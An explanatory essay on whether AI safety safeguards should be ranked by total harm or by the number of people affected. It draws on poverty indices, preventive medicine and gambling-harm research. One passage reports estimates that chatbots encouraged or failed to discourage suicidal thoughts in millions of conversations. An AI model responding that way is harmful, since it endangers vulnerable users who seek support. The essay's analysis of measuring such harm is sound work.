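# Choosing between total harm and number of people affected when ranking AI safety interventions

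## How the two measures work and when they disagree

Companies that run AI systems and governments that regulate them know of more safeguards than they have the money and staff to put in place, so they have to rank them. They can rank by total harm, which means adding up the harm to every person in a common unit and preferring the safeguard that reduces the sum most. Or they can rank by headcount, the number of people affected, regardless of how badly each is affected. Health and poverty economists have argued over versions of this choice for decades. Little has been written about it in AI safety, although developers face it whenever they weigh a general safeguard, which changes the system for every user, against a targeted one, which deals only with a small group of users or deployments that look high-risk.

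In this invented example, the two measures favor different safeguards. A chatbot service has 10 million users, and its owner can add one of two safeguards. The general safeguard would spare 1,000,000 users a small harm of 0.01 units each. The targeted safeguard would spare 5,000 users a serious harm of 10 units each.

| | People helped | Harm spared per person | Total harm spared |
|---|---|---|---|
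| General measure | 1,000,000 | 0.01 units | 10,000 units |
| Targeted measure | 5,000 | 10 units | 50,000 units |

The general measure scores 200 times as high as the other on headcount but only one-fifth as high on total harm. This is called a ranking reversal, and a short derivation shows when to expect one.

Let measure A help *N* people by *a* units each, and let measure B help *n* people by *b* units each, with *N* larger than *n*. A wins on headcount by construction. B wins on total harm when

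*n* × *b* > *N* × *a*

and dividing both sides by *n* × *a* gives

*b* / *a* > *N* / *n*.

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The measure that helps fewer people prevents more total harm if its benefit per person is more than this many times the other measure's. Here the ratio is 1,000,000 / 5,000, or 200. The targeted measure's benefit per person is 10 / 0.01, or 1,000, times the general measure's. Since 1,000 exceeds 200, the targeted measure ranks first on total harm, even though the general measure helps more people.

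If the targeted measure's benefit per person drops from 10 units to 1 and nothing else changes, it spares 5,000 units of harm while the general measure spares 10,000. The general measure then ranks higher on both total harm and number of people affected. The targeted measure's benefit per person is still 100 times larger than the general measure's, but it would have to be 200 times larger, or 2 units, for the two to tie on total harm.

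Benefits vary from person to person, but the condition still holds if *a* and *b* are averages over the people helped. The headcount does change if the planner is wrong about who benefits. Suppose only 50 of the 5,000 users benefit from the targeted measure, gaining 1,000 units each. The total is still 50,000 units, but the headcount drops from 5,000 to 50.

The size of the unit doesn't matter either, since multiplying every harm in the example by seven leaves both rankings unchanged. The comparison does need a severity weight, which is the number of mild harms treated as equal to one severe harm. In the example, it is 1,000.

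### Two headcounts that people confuse

The number of people an intervention helps can mean the number helped at all, which is the count used so far, or the number brought below some threshold of serious harm. These two counts may rank interventions in opposite orders.

Suppose serious harm begins at 5 units. In the example, the targeted measure reduces the harm to each of the 5,000 users from 12 units to 2, while the general measure reduces the harm to each of the million users from 0.02 units to 0.01. The general measure still helps 200 times as many people. But the targeted measure brings 5,000 people below the threshold and the general measure brings none, so counting only those people favors the targeted measure, as total harm does.

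The threshold count can also give odd results. If the 5,000 people had started at 30 units, the same safeguard would have left them at 20 and scored zero, even though it would have prevented just as much harm. A safeguard that moves people from 5.1 units to 4.9 would get full credit. Economists who study poverty are familiar with this problem and have a formula in which changing one exponent turns a count of people into a sum of shortfalls.

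### Whom to count

Users are the easiest people to count because the company has their accounts, but they are often not the people harmed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examines how AI use leads to harm, drawing on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses. In some of the clearest cases, the user causes the harm. People use "nudify" apps to make intimate images of others without consent, and the victims, overwhelmingly women and girls, may never have used the app. State-sponsored hackers used ChatGPT for phishing, targeting people who worked in defence, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency.

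Non-users can also be harmed without anyone intending it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that sets voluntary standards for multinational companies, lists several such groups in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026): workers whose employers monitor them with AI, people who receive government services that rely on it, and people whose private data was used in training. Here, an affected person is anyone who suffers harm, whether or not they use the system.

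Counting affected persons instead of users can greatly change the break-even ratio. If the 5,000 people in the invented example are abusers of an image tool with 20 victims each, the targeted measure's count rises from 5,000 users to 100,000 affected persons, and the break-even ratio falls from 200 to 10. With 300 victims each, the targeted measure would help 1.5 million people and also rank first by number of people affected.

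Some measures count conversations or deployments instead of people. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) want analysts to fill in a fixed template before they start: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The subject can be people, conversations or deployments, so analysts can ask several valid questions about the same harm. In the paper's case study, the subject is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The researchers estimate that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations rose from roughly 4 million to 12 million, so the number of bad responses rose by two thirds while the rate fell from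 60% to about a third.

These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published percentages to every other company's chatbot. The count also doesn't show how many people were affected, since one person may have had many of the conversations. It doesn't measure total harm either, although Mengesha and colleagues call it that, because each conversation adds one to the count whether nothing came of it or somebody died.

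### Harm that happened, or harm that might

Past incidents and forecasts of future ones require different calculations. The OECD guidance covers both "actual and potential adverse impacts", and the OECD asks companies to prioritize them by severity and likelihood. The usual way to combine severity and likelihood is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results.

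*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) examines what happens when expected harm is added up across a whole population. In the simplest case, every harm is one unit, person *i* suffers it with probability *p*ᵢ, and the expected total is *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ. A policy that is certain to harm one named person then scores 1, as does a policy that gives each of *n* people a 1-in-*n* chance of the same harm. Many people feel quite differently about the two policies, and psychologists have found that singling out one victim especially troubles us.

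When harm is only a risk, headcount becomes ambiguous sooner than total harm does. In a case that Beckers and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, so on average five of them will die. A safeguard that removes the risk could be counted as helping five million people or five. Both counts are defensible, and choosing one over the other changes the break-even ratio by a factor of a million. Anyone who reports a headcount for a preventive safeguard has chosen one of these counts, often without noticing.

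Expected harm has a different weakness, which is that people don't reliably choose the option that minimizes it. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car has a fatal accident once in a million trips at the speed limit and once in two million at 80% of the limit. They score a death as a loss of 1,000,000 units and a slower trip as a loss of 0.1. Driving slower reduces the expected loss from accidents by 0.5 units a trip, which outweighs the 0.1 lost to the slower trip. They suppose that most buyers would still want the faster car after hearing the numbers. To account for this, they adjust each probability before multiplying it by the loss, lowering the ones people ignore and raising the ones that frighten them. This seems right as a description of behaviour, but it is riskier as advice to a safety team, because a rule that rounds small probabilities down to zero also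 removes most of the case for guarding against rare disasters.

### Per measure, or per dollar

The example so far has compared the safeguards without considering what they cost. Suppose the general safeguard costs $100,000 and the targeted one, which needs trained staff to review cases, costs $2 million. The general safeguard then prevents 0.1 units of harm per dollar and the targeted one 0.025, so the general safeguard now ranks higher on both measures. Including costs multiplies the break-even ratio by the ratio of the costs, which is 20 here. To break even, the targeted safeguard's benefit per person would have to be 4,000 times larger than the general one's, but in this example it is only 1,000 times larger.

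The right comparison depends on what is scarce. If the owner can afford either safeguard but has room for only one, the whole-measure figures are the right ones. The per-dollar figures are better when a fixed budget has to cover many safeguards and each can be scaled to the money spent on it.

Besides costing money, an intervention can harm users. If a general measure annoys all 10 million users, at 0.001 units of harm each, the total is 10,000 units, which cancels its entire benefit in the example. A targeted measure produces false positives, which are users or requests wrongly treated as high-risk. If it wrongly locks out 50,000 people, at 0.1 units each, its net benefit falls from 50,000 units to 45,000. A count of the people helped leaves out both harms unless somebody subtracts the people made worse off.

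### What a common unit of harm needs

Everything above assumes a unit of harm. Public health uses the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which researchers developed in the early 1990s for the Global Burden of Disease study, a continuing attempt to measure the world's ill health. The DALY measures both death and illness in years. The World Health Organization text *The Global Burden of Disease concept* sets out the formulas. Years of life lost are the number of deaths times the standard life expectancy at the age of death. Years lived with disability are the number of new cases, times a disability weight between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (death), times the average duration in years. DALYs are the sum of the two. A death that takes away 40 years therefore counts for 40 DALYs, and an illness with a weight of 0.1 that lasts ten years counts for 1, so the severity weight of the death relative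 to the illness is 40.

Voigt and King (2014) explain in *Disability weights in the global burden of disease 2010 study* that the combined measure is meant to compare conditions whose symptoms and outcomes differ. Published data include cases where this measure reverses the ranking by number of people affected. Husøy, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2023* that 24.9% of the world's population has tension-type headache and 14.1% has migraine. Yet migraine accounts for 90% of the years lived with disability that headaches cause, 487.5 out of 541.9 per 100,000 people.

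Tension-type headache affects about 1.8 times as many people as migraine, so the break-even ratio is 1.8, and migraine causes the larger total if it is more than 1.8 times as bad per sufferer. The disability weight for time spent with a migraine is 0.441, about 12 times the 0.037 for a tension-type headache. After also accounting for how long people spend in pain and how many make their headaches worse by overusing painkillers, the burden per sufferer is roughly 16 times higher for migraine. The estimates are uncertain (the range for migraine is 323.0 to 678.8), but the gap is far too wide for that to change the ranking. An earlier round of the same work, *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2021*, estimates that 2.0 billion people had tension-type headache and 1.2 billion had migraine, and reaches the same ranking.

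This is a ranking of diseases. To rank treatments, we would also need to know how much of each burden a treatment can remove. For example, headache from medication overuse, which by definition means pain on at least 15 days a month, makes up more than half of the disability that Husøy and colleagues attribute to tension-type headache. A campaign against overuse could therefore greatly reduce the disability from tension-type headache, the milder disorder, without reaching most people who have it.

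A unit like this works only if harms can be compared as ratios, so that "twelve times as bad" means something, and compared across people. Beckers and colleagues point out that a simple sum treats one person's harm of 1 as identical to another's and ignores fairness. For example, a policy that does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people, in a population of 100,000, gets the same score whether chance picks the 1,000 or they all come from one poor minority. Headcount ignores this difference too. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the average harm in a group named beforehand exceeds the population's average by some margin. Some philosophers reject the sum outright, because enough mild headaches would then outweigh a death.

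The unit of harm also needs a zero point from which to measure. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can stay on a medicine that leaves her at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), or have surgery that cures her but kills with a small probability *p*. Measured from full health, the medicine does 0.5 units of harm and the surgery does an expected *p*, so surgery is the less harmful choice. Measured from the 0.5 she has grown used to, the medicine does no harm and the surgery does an expected 0.5 × *p*, so the medicine is the less harmful choice, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

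There is no equivalent of the DALY for AI harms. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, sorts harms into broad categories such as psychological, financial and reputational, and it is hard to say how much reputational harm equals a given financial loss. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The data cover ten kinds of harm, each graded separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so every incident has 30 severity ratings. Adding up these ratings would require weights for the different kinds of harm and a scale on which a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

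The same records have fields for the number of people, which is much of headcount's appeal. Nobody has to convert humiliation and debt into a common unit, outsiders can check the count, and a company doesn't have to put a number on a customer's death. But a headcount still gives each person's harm a severity weight of one, so a person who loses an afternoon counts as much as a person who dies.

The number of people harmed also depends on how harm is defined. For example, two treatments might exist for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive. A definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson compares each treatment with no treatment, so Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10 patients in 100. *Quantifying Harm* also compares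 the treatments with each other, so under its definition Treatment 1 harms 16 patients in 100 and Treatment 2 harms 20.

A team without a unit for measuring harm can still use the break-even ratio, which requires only the two headcounts. In the invented example the ratio is 200, so the team has to judge whether the grave harm is more than 200 times as bad as the mild one. If the grave harm is a suicide attempt and the mild one is a wasted afternoon, almost everyone would agree that it is, and people who set the weight at 1,000 and at 100,000 will choose the same safeguard. If the harms are lost wages, a month's loss is clearly not 200 times as bad as a day's. The exact weight matters only when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the ratio.

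## Anti-poverty budgets: helping the most people or the poorest

The formula that turns a count of people into a sum of shortfalls came out of work on hunger in Kenya. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke recall in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (2010) that Kenya's 1979–1983 development plan aimed to reduce malnutrition, but planners knew almost nothing about how many poor households there were, where they lived or how poor they were. A large rural survey had the data, but Thorbecke, who was advising the government, needed a way to add up poverty across households. In *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984), the three proposed a formula for this with one adjustable number.

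The formula needs a poverty line, *z*. A poor person's shortfall, *g*, is the amount by which their income falls below that line. Divide each shortfall by *z*, raise the result to a power α, add up the results for the *k* people who are poor, and divide by the size of the whole population, *M*:

*P* = (1/*M*) × [(*g*₁/*z*)ᵅ + (*g*₂/*z*)ᵅ + … + (*g*ₖ/*z*)ᵅ]

When α is 0, every poor person counts as 1, so *P* is the share of people who are poor. When α is 1, each poor person counts in proportion to how far their income falls below the poverty line, so *P* measures the total shortfall. When α is 2, someone twice as far below the line counts four times as much. As α increases further, the poorest people count for more, until only the very poorest count.

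Suppose the poverty line is 10, four poor people have incomes of 9, 8, 4 and 1, and the government has 3 units of money to give away. Their shortfalls are 1, 2, 6 and 9. The table leaves out the divisions by *z* and *M*, which don't affect the ranking when the line and the population stay the same.

| Use of the money | People who get money | People still poor | Total gap | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
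| Nothing spent | 0 | 4 | 18 | 122 |
| Lift the two richest to the line | 2 | 2 | 15 | 117 |
| Give it all to the poorest | 1 | 4 | 15 | 77 |
| Give 0.75 to each | 4 | 4 | 15 | 97.25 |

Lifting the two least poor people out of poverty halves the number of poor people but cuts the sum of squared gaps by only 5. Giving the whole budget to the poorest person cuts that sum by 45 but leaves all four people poor. The total gap falls to 15 either way, because a unit of money closes one unit of shortfall whoever gets it. Equal payments help the most people but lift nobody out of poverty, so they achieve nothing by the measure poverty economists call "headcount", the number of people below the line.

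### How the exponent decides who gets the money

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved that this pattern is general. If α is below 1, as it is for the headcount, the best policy is to lift the richest of the poor to the line, then the next richest, until the money runs out. If α is above 1, the best policy is to raise the poorest person's income until it equals the next poorest person's, then raise both together, and so on. If α is exactly 1, every division of the money is equally good as long as nobody gets more than they need to reach the line. Whether to start with the richest or the poorest of the poor therefore depends only on α, not on the incomes or the budget.

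This is because α determines how much a one-unit reduction counts for shortfalls of different sizes. With α at 2, reducing a shortfall from 9 to 8 lowers the sum by 17, while reducing one from 2 to 1 lowers it by only 3. With α at ½, the formula adds up the square roots of the shortfalls, so reducing one from 9 to 8 lowers the sum by about 0.17, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1.

The proof assumes that the government has already raised a fixed budget, can't take money from the poor, knows everyone's income, and can pay any amount to any person. The ban on taking money from the poor matters a great deal for the headcount, because without it the government could take 1 unit from the poorest person in the example and give it to the person with 9. The number of poor people would fall from 4 to 3, but the poorest person would have nothing. The total gap would stay at 18, while the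 sum of squared gaps would rise from 122 to 140.

Foster and colleagues call the headcount policy "remarkably regressive" even with the ban. It can also waste money. *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy with an Egalitarian Constraint* (Subramanian, 2004) gives an example in which three people have incomes of 10, 30 and 40 rupees, the poverty line is 50, and the budget is 40. Lifting the two richest to the line costs 30. The poorest person would need 40 to reach it, so the last 10 rupees can't reduce the headcount, and Subramanian assumes that the government spends them on something else. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, likewise notes that a policymaker judged on the headcount has no incentive to spend what is left. The total gap in Subramanian's example falls from 70 to 40, but spending the whole budget on the three people would have reduced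 it to 30. The headcount policy can therefore leave a larger total gap even when every rupee is equally effective.

A fairness rule can also change who gets the money. Subramanian adds a requirement that nobody may get less than someone who is less poor. If the goal is still to reduce the headcount, the best option is now to give all 40 rupees to the poorest person rather than starting with the least poor. That person reaches the poverty line and ends up richer than the others, but only one person escapes poverty instead of two.

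### When crossing the line matters in itself

These results make the headcount look like a poor guide to spending, but Fields and Bourguignon (1997) partly defend it in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*. They distinguish between the loss from being poor at all and the additional loss from being poorer. Their main example comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that a respectable day-labourer in the Europe of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. On their reading, a labourer who is a penny short of the price of the shirt suffers the full shame. Likewise, an income too low for an adequate diet may do lasting damage that a slightly higher income would prevent.

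If they are right, the harm drops suddenly when a person reaches the poverty line. Fields and Bourguignon therefore give every poor person a fixed loss, δ, in addition to the loss that grows with the shortfall. This adds δ times the number of poor people to the total loss.

In the four-person example, with squared gaps, this leaves three policies worth considering:

| Use of the money | Total loss | Best when δ is |
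|---|---|---|
| Give all 3 to the poorest | 77 + 4δ | below 12 |
| Lift the person with 9, give 2 to the poorest | 89 + 3δ | between 12 and 28 |
| Lift the people with 9 and 8 | 117 + 2δ | above 28 |

A δ of 12 makes being poor at all as bad as a shortfall of about 3.5, and a δ of 28 raises that to about 5.3. The middle policy is new, because under the original formula the government never has to split its money between the poorest and the least poor. Fields and Bourguignon consider measures that add up a separate loss for each person and give more weight to deeper poverty. They show that, among these measures, a split can be the best policy only if the loss jumps at the poverty line.

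Splitting the budget between the poorest people and those closest to the poverty line often makes practical sense. Bourguignon and Fields had already given an example in their 1990 paper, using an index by the economist Amartya Sen that combines the headcount, the average shortfall and inequality among the poor. In their example, the poverty line is $20 and there are ten poor people. One has 10 cents, eight have $10 each and one has $19.90. The government has $10.10 to spend. Lifting the richest of the ten to the line costs 10 cents, and lifting anyone else costs at least $10. The index falls from 0.0589 to about 0.049 if the government lifts two people or spends everything on the poorest, but to 0.045 if it spends 10 cents on the person with $19.90 and the rest at the bottom.

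Fields and Bourguignon leave the size of δ to whoever uses the measure. Esposito and Lambert, in *A fourth ‘I’ of poverty*, show that if δ is at least as large as the shortfall-based loss of a person with no income, lifting someone over the line always counts as an improvement, even if the money comes from a poorer person. That threshold is 100 in the four-person example, but once δ is above 18, taking the poorest person's only unit of income to lift the person with 9 already reduces the total loss. Ruling out every transfer of this kind would require a δ below 4, and then the whole budget goes to the poorest person. In this example, whenever δ is large enough to change how the government spends its money, taking income from some poor people to lift others over the line can also reduce the total loss.

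*Poverty, Inequality and Redistribution under Lexicographic Social Welfare* raises the related objection that a person just short of the line can take priority over a person with almost nothing, because the same small payment removes all of δ for the first and barely helps the second. It quotes the economist Martin Ravallion, who argued that anyone who thinks the poorest should always come first has to reject jumps. The objection is weaker when the person near the line needs only a few cents, since the poorest then give up only a few cents, and stronger when δ is large enough to divert much of the budget. The paper proposes helping the poorest until inequality falls to an acceptable level, which someone still has to choose, and only then helping people near the line.

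Harold Watts, an economist whom Esposito and Lambert cite, thought that people don't suddenly escape the afflictions of poverty by crossing any particular poverty line. The case for counting the people who cross a line is good when it marks a real change in their lives, such as being able to afford an adequate diet, but much weaker when a statistician drew it for convenience.

### What a plain total recommends

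The two policies tie on the total gap because the ratio of their benefits per person exactly equals the break-even ratio. Lifting the two richest gives two people an average of 1.5 units each, while the alternative gives one person twice that, 3 units. When the budget is fixed and money is equally effective everywhere, the totals always tie, so a plain total gives no reason to prefer the poorest.

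The total gap does give a reason to choose when some help works better than other help. Suppose a third of the money meant for the poorest person goes on delivery, so only 2 units arrive. The total gap is then 16, compared with 15 for lifting the two richest, so lifting the two richest ranks first by both total gap and headcount. Now suppose the money buys tools that raise the poorest person's income by 2 units for every unit spent. Their income rises from 1 to 7 and the total gap falls to 12. This produces a ranking reversal, because helping the poorest now ranks first by total gap while lifting the two richest still ranks first by headcount.

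Lack of information also makes some money less effective. A government may know which villages are poor without knowing which households are, so that some of the money it gives to a village goes to people who aren't poor. Take two invented villages of 100 people each, with a poverty line of 10:

| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people | 60 | 30 |
| Shortfall of each | 2 | 8 |
| Total gap | 120 | 240 |
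| Fall in total gap if every resident gets 1 unit | 60 | 30 |
| Fall in squared gaps if every resident gets 1 unit | 180 | 450 |

Village B has twice the total gap, but a government that wants to reduce the total gap should start with village A, because more of its residents are poor and so less of the money goes to people who aren't. The headcount is the right guide to where to spend here, even though the aim is to reduce a total. A government that wants to reduce squared gaps should start with village B. The economist Ravi Kanbur found the general rule, which Foster and colleagues describe. A government that wants to reduce poverty measured with a given α should start with the group that has the most poverty measured with α minus 1.

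The other reason to prefer the poorest is a severity weight that rises the further someone is below the poverty line. Foster and colleagues give an example from small-scale lending. A lender that covers its own costs can reach only people at 90% of the poverty line, while a subsidized one reaches people at 50%. Both raise their clients' incomes by the same small amount, so they reduce the total gap equally, and neither changes the headcount. But the subsidized lender reduces squared gaps five times as much, because its clients start five times as far below the line. Whether that justifies the subsidy depends on its cost and on whether squaring is the right weight.

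Squaring each person's shortfall has two possible justifications. One is that each further unit of shortfall may do more harm than the last, since a person might first give up bus fares and later give up meals. The squared gap is then an attempt to measure total harm, and evidence about people's lives could show whether 2 is the right power. The other is that the government may want to put the poorest first even when the benefit to them is no larger. This is a moral view, which income data cannot confirm.

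Foster and colleagues concede that the headcount is still the most common measure of poverty. People understand at once what it means for 40% of a population to be poor, but a squared gap means little unless it is compared with another. The United Nations' first Millennium Development Goal included a target to halve the proportion of people living on less than a dollar a day. Mexico instead used the squared gap for Progresa, the conditional cash payment program it started in 1997, and wrote the formula into the law.

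## Preventive medicine: when most harm falls on people at low risk

The poverty formulas assume that a government can see who is worst off. Doctors trying to prevent disease can only estimate each person's risk, because the people they want to help aren't ill yet. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that doctors who concentrate on the people at highest risk will often miss most of the disease. He made the argument about heart disease in *Strategy of prevention* (1981) and extended it to other conditions in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985).

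Rose compared two strategies. The high-risk strategy, a targeted measure, is to screen for the people most likely to fall ill and then treat or advise them. The population strategy, a general measure, is to try to lower everyone's risk a little, for example by reducing air pollution or getting people to wear seat belts.

Rose thought doctors neglect the population strategy because they ask why a patient fell ill, not why the disease is common. Middle-aged civil servants in London had much higher blood pressure than Kenyan nomads of the same age. Screening the civil servants would find the men with the highest readings, but it wouldn't explain why high blood pressure was so common in London. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies of individuals would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

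His clearest figures are for Down syndrome, which is more common in the babies of older mothers:

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of all cases | Cases per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

The risk is about 50 times higher for a mother of 45 or over than for one under 30. But mothers under 30 have so many more babies that they account for half the cases, while mothers over 40 account for 13%.

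### How many cases come from the high-risk group

A short formula gives the high-risk group's share of cases. Let the group make up a fraction *p* of a population of *M* people, let everyone else have a risk *r*, and let the group's risk be *R* times as high. The group then has *p* × *M* × *R* × *r* cases and everyone else has (1 − *p*) × *M* × *r*. Dividing the group's cases by all the cases, *M* and *r* cancel:

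share of cases = *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*)

If 5% of people have ten times the usual risk, their share of cases is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. A high-risk group that makes up a fraction *p* of the population has most of the cases only if its relative risk *R* is larger than (1 − *p*)/*p*. Here that threshold is 19, the break-even ratio again, because there are 19 people at ordinary risk for each person at high risk. The formula works for any group, including chatbot users whom a company judges to be in distress.

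Rose's figures for heart attacks come from the Heart Disease Prevention Project, a British trial that followed men for five years. Ischaemia is a poor supply of blood to the heart. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula to his figures.

| Men picked out by | Share of men | Share of heart attacks | Had one within five years | Risk relative to other men | Relative risk needed for half the cases |
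|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors alone | 15% | 32% | 7% | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Signs of ischaemia | 16% | 41% | 11% | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Both | 2% | 12% | 22% | 6.7 | 49 |

Each of the three tests finds well under half of the heart attacks. Requiring both signs identifies men at much higher risk, but it misses 88% of the cases, and 78% of the men it identifies have no heart attack in the five years. Rose had long congratulated himself on his low risk, but coronary heart disease was by far the most common cause of death among men like him.

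If every heart attack counts as equally bad, total harm is proportional to the number of heart attacks. Most of that harm then falls on people at low or moderate risk, so a measure applied to everyone can rank first both on total harm prevented and on the number of people helped. Rose used data from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease, to calculate that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to about a 30% reduction in deaths attributable to blood pressure.

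However, a group's share of cases sets only an upper limit on what a targeted measure can achieve. In the invented example where the high-risk group has 34% of cases, a treatment that prevents half of those prevents 17% of all cases. A general measure that cuts everyone's risk by 10% would prevent 10%, even though about two thirds of cases are outside the high-risk group.

### What each strategy does well and badly

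Rose acknowledged that the high-risk strategy has advantages. People take advice more seriously when they have a particular reason to follow it. In a trial he helped run, researchers screened about 20,000 London civil servants, chose roughly 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a random half of them. Rose called the results excellent and thought it helped that the men knew why they had been chosen. The strategy also directs doctors' limited time to where it does the most good, and side effects are easier to justify in people who have more to gain.

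But risk changes with age, so doctors have to keep screening, and the people who turn up are often those least at risk. Screening also finds many borderline cases for which doctors have no suitable treatment. Each generation has new people at high risk because the causes remain. It is also hard to eat or drink differently from everyone around you.

The population strategy tries to remove the causes of disease. Once not smoking is normal, for instance, few people need persuading. The strategy's main weakness is what Rose called the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. Later writers often use the name for the related finding that most cases come from people at low risk. Such small benefits don't motivate patients or doctors much, and many doctors who began advising patients to quit smoking became discouraged when only 5 or 10%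 did.

A small benefit can also be outweighed by a small risk. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. Rose was therefore willing to presume that removing a harmful exposure, such as smoke, was safe, but he wanted good evidence of safety before anyone gave a whole population something new, such as a drug.

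He thought the two strategies rarely compete and that many diseases need both, though he gave priority to controlling the causes. But they compete when one budget has to pay for both.

### Gambling: when the harms differ in severity

Rose compared cases of the same disease, so he didn't need severity weights. Gambling harms range from losing a little spending money to losing a job or a marriage, which makes gambling a better test of whether people at low risk bear most of the total harm.

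Most studies sort gamblers with a questionnaire called the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which has four categories: no-risk, low-risk, moderate-risk and problem gamblers. The names are misleading. Browne and Rockloff (2017) explain in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling* that "low-risk" means a gambler has few symptoms now, not that they are unlikely to have trouble later. Some of the symptoms are themselves harms, so the index partly measures the outcome it is supposed to predict.

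When researchers count gambling harms, lower-risk groups usually account for most of them. In *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (2018), Browne and Rockloff surveyed people who had gambled on something other than lotteries in the past six months and asked about 72 possible harms. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) reports that low- and moderate-risk gamblers accounted for more than half the cases of most of these harms, including serious ones such as job loss and domestic violence. Low-risk gamblers in Massachusetts reported nearly three quarters of all harms before the state's casinos opened, according to UMass Amherst's *Most Gambling Harms in Massachusetts Reported by Low-risk Gamblers*.

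These counts are hard to interpret because a lost job and a smaller savings account each count as one harm. *National burden of gambling in Japan* estimates that 4.4 million people had financial harms, most commonly reduced savings, less spending money and less spent on recreation. Some studies also count behavior that may not be harmful in itself. In *The extent and distribution of gambling-related harms and the prevention paradox*, Canale, Vieno and Griffiths (2016) adapted their list of harms from the criteria for diagnosing gambling addiction. They found rates of 16.4% for signs of dependence and 7.9% for chasing losses, but only 2.2% for social harms such as legal or relationship problems.

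The pattern weakens when researchers look only at more severe harms. Browne and colleagues describe a New South Wales survey of 21 moderate to severe harms, in which problem gamblers had about half of the harms reported. In a Finnish survey, people with less severe problems controlling their gambling had most of the financial, emotional and work-related harms, but people with more severe problems had most of the harms to health and relationships. In their review *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, Raybould, Larkin and Tunney (2021) found that the most severe harms were most common among problem gamblers. They suggest scoring each person's harms by severity as well as number.

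In *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, Delfabbro and King (2017) argue that researchers should set a meaningful threshold for counting someone as harmed, because if the threshold is low enough, most harmed people will always be low-risk gamblers. Delfabbro and others later tried several thresholds on an online panel of 554 gamblers and found that each risk group's share of the harmed people changed greatly with the threshold. Browne and Rockloff reply that any threshold is arbitrary and that each person's harm should be measured on a continuous scale, as public health researchers do for diseases.

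Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022) describe a 2016 study in Victoria, led by Browne, in which researchers showed people bundles of harms based on survey answers and asked them to rate the bundles against known diseases. They used the time trade-off method, in which people say how much life they would give up to be free of a condition. Low-risk gamblers generally rated their bundles as less severe, but there were so many of them that their total harm was the largest. In a later Victorian survey of 10,638 people, the estimated loss of quality of life was 0.44 for problem gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.13 for low-risk gamblers, on a scale where 1 is the difference between full health and a life not worth living.

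Other severity-weighted estimates are similar. Blackman and colleagues, whose work Browne and colleagues review, used differences in personal wellbeing to attribute 46.2% of the harm to low-risk gamblers, 38.5% to moderate-risk gamblers and 15.3% to problem gamblers. A study in Tasmania put problem gamblers' share at 17.8%.

So weighting by severity favors the high-risk group only if the weights rise steeply enough, as the following illustration shows. The headcounts come from *The association between gambling frequency and risk of harm*, which uses health surveys of 16,648 adults in England and Scotland. The losses per person are the Victorian figures, and the average number of harms per person comes from a ten-item checklist used in Tasmania.

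| Group | People | Loss per person | Total loss | Harms per person | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 619 | 0.13 | 80 | 0.59 | 365 |
| Moderate-risk | 239 | 0.29 | 69 | 2.16 | 517 |
| High-risk (problem gamblers) | 117 | 0.44 | 51 | 5.57 | 651 |

The low-risk group has the largest total loss but the smallest number of harms. It has 5.3 times as many people as the high-risk group, so the two groups' totals would be equal if the average high-risk gambler had 5.3 times as much loss or as many harms as the average low-risk gambler. High-risk gamblers lose only 3.4 times as much each, but have 9.4 times as many harms. The table leaves out 15,673 people in the no-risk group. If they all gambled and had the Tasmanian average of 0.057 harms each, they would add 893 harms, more than any other group.

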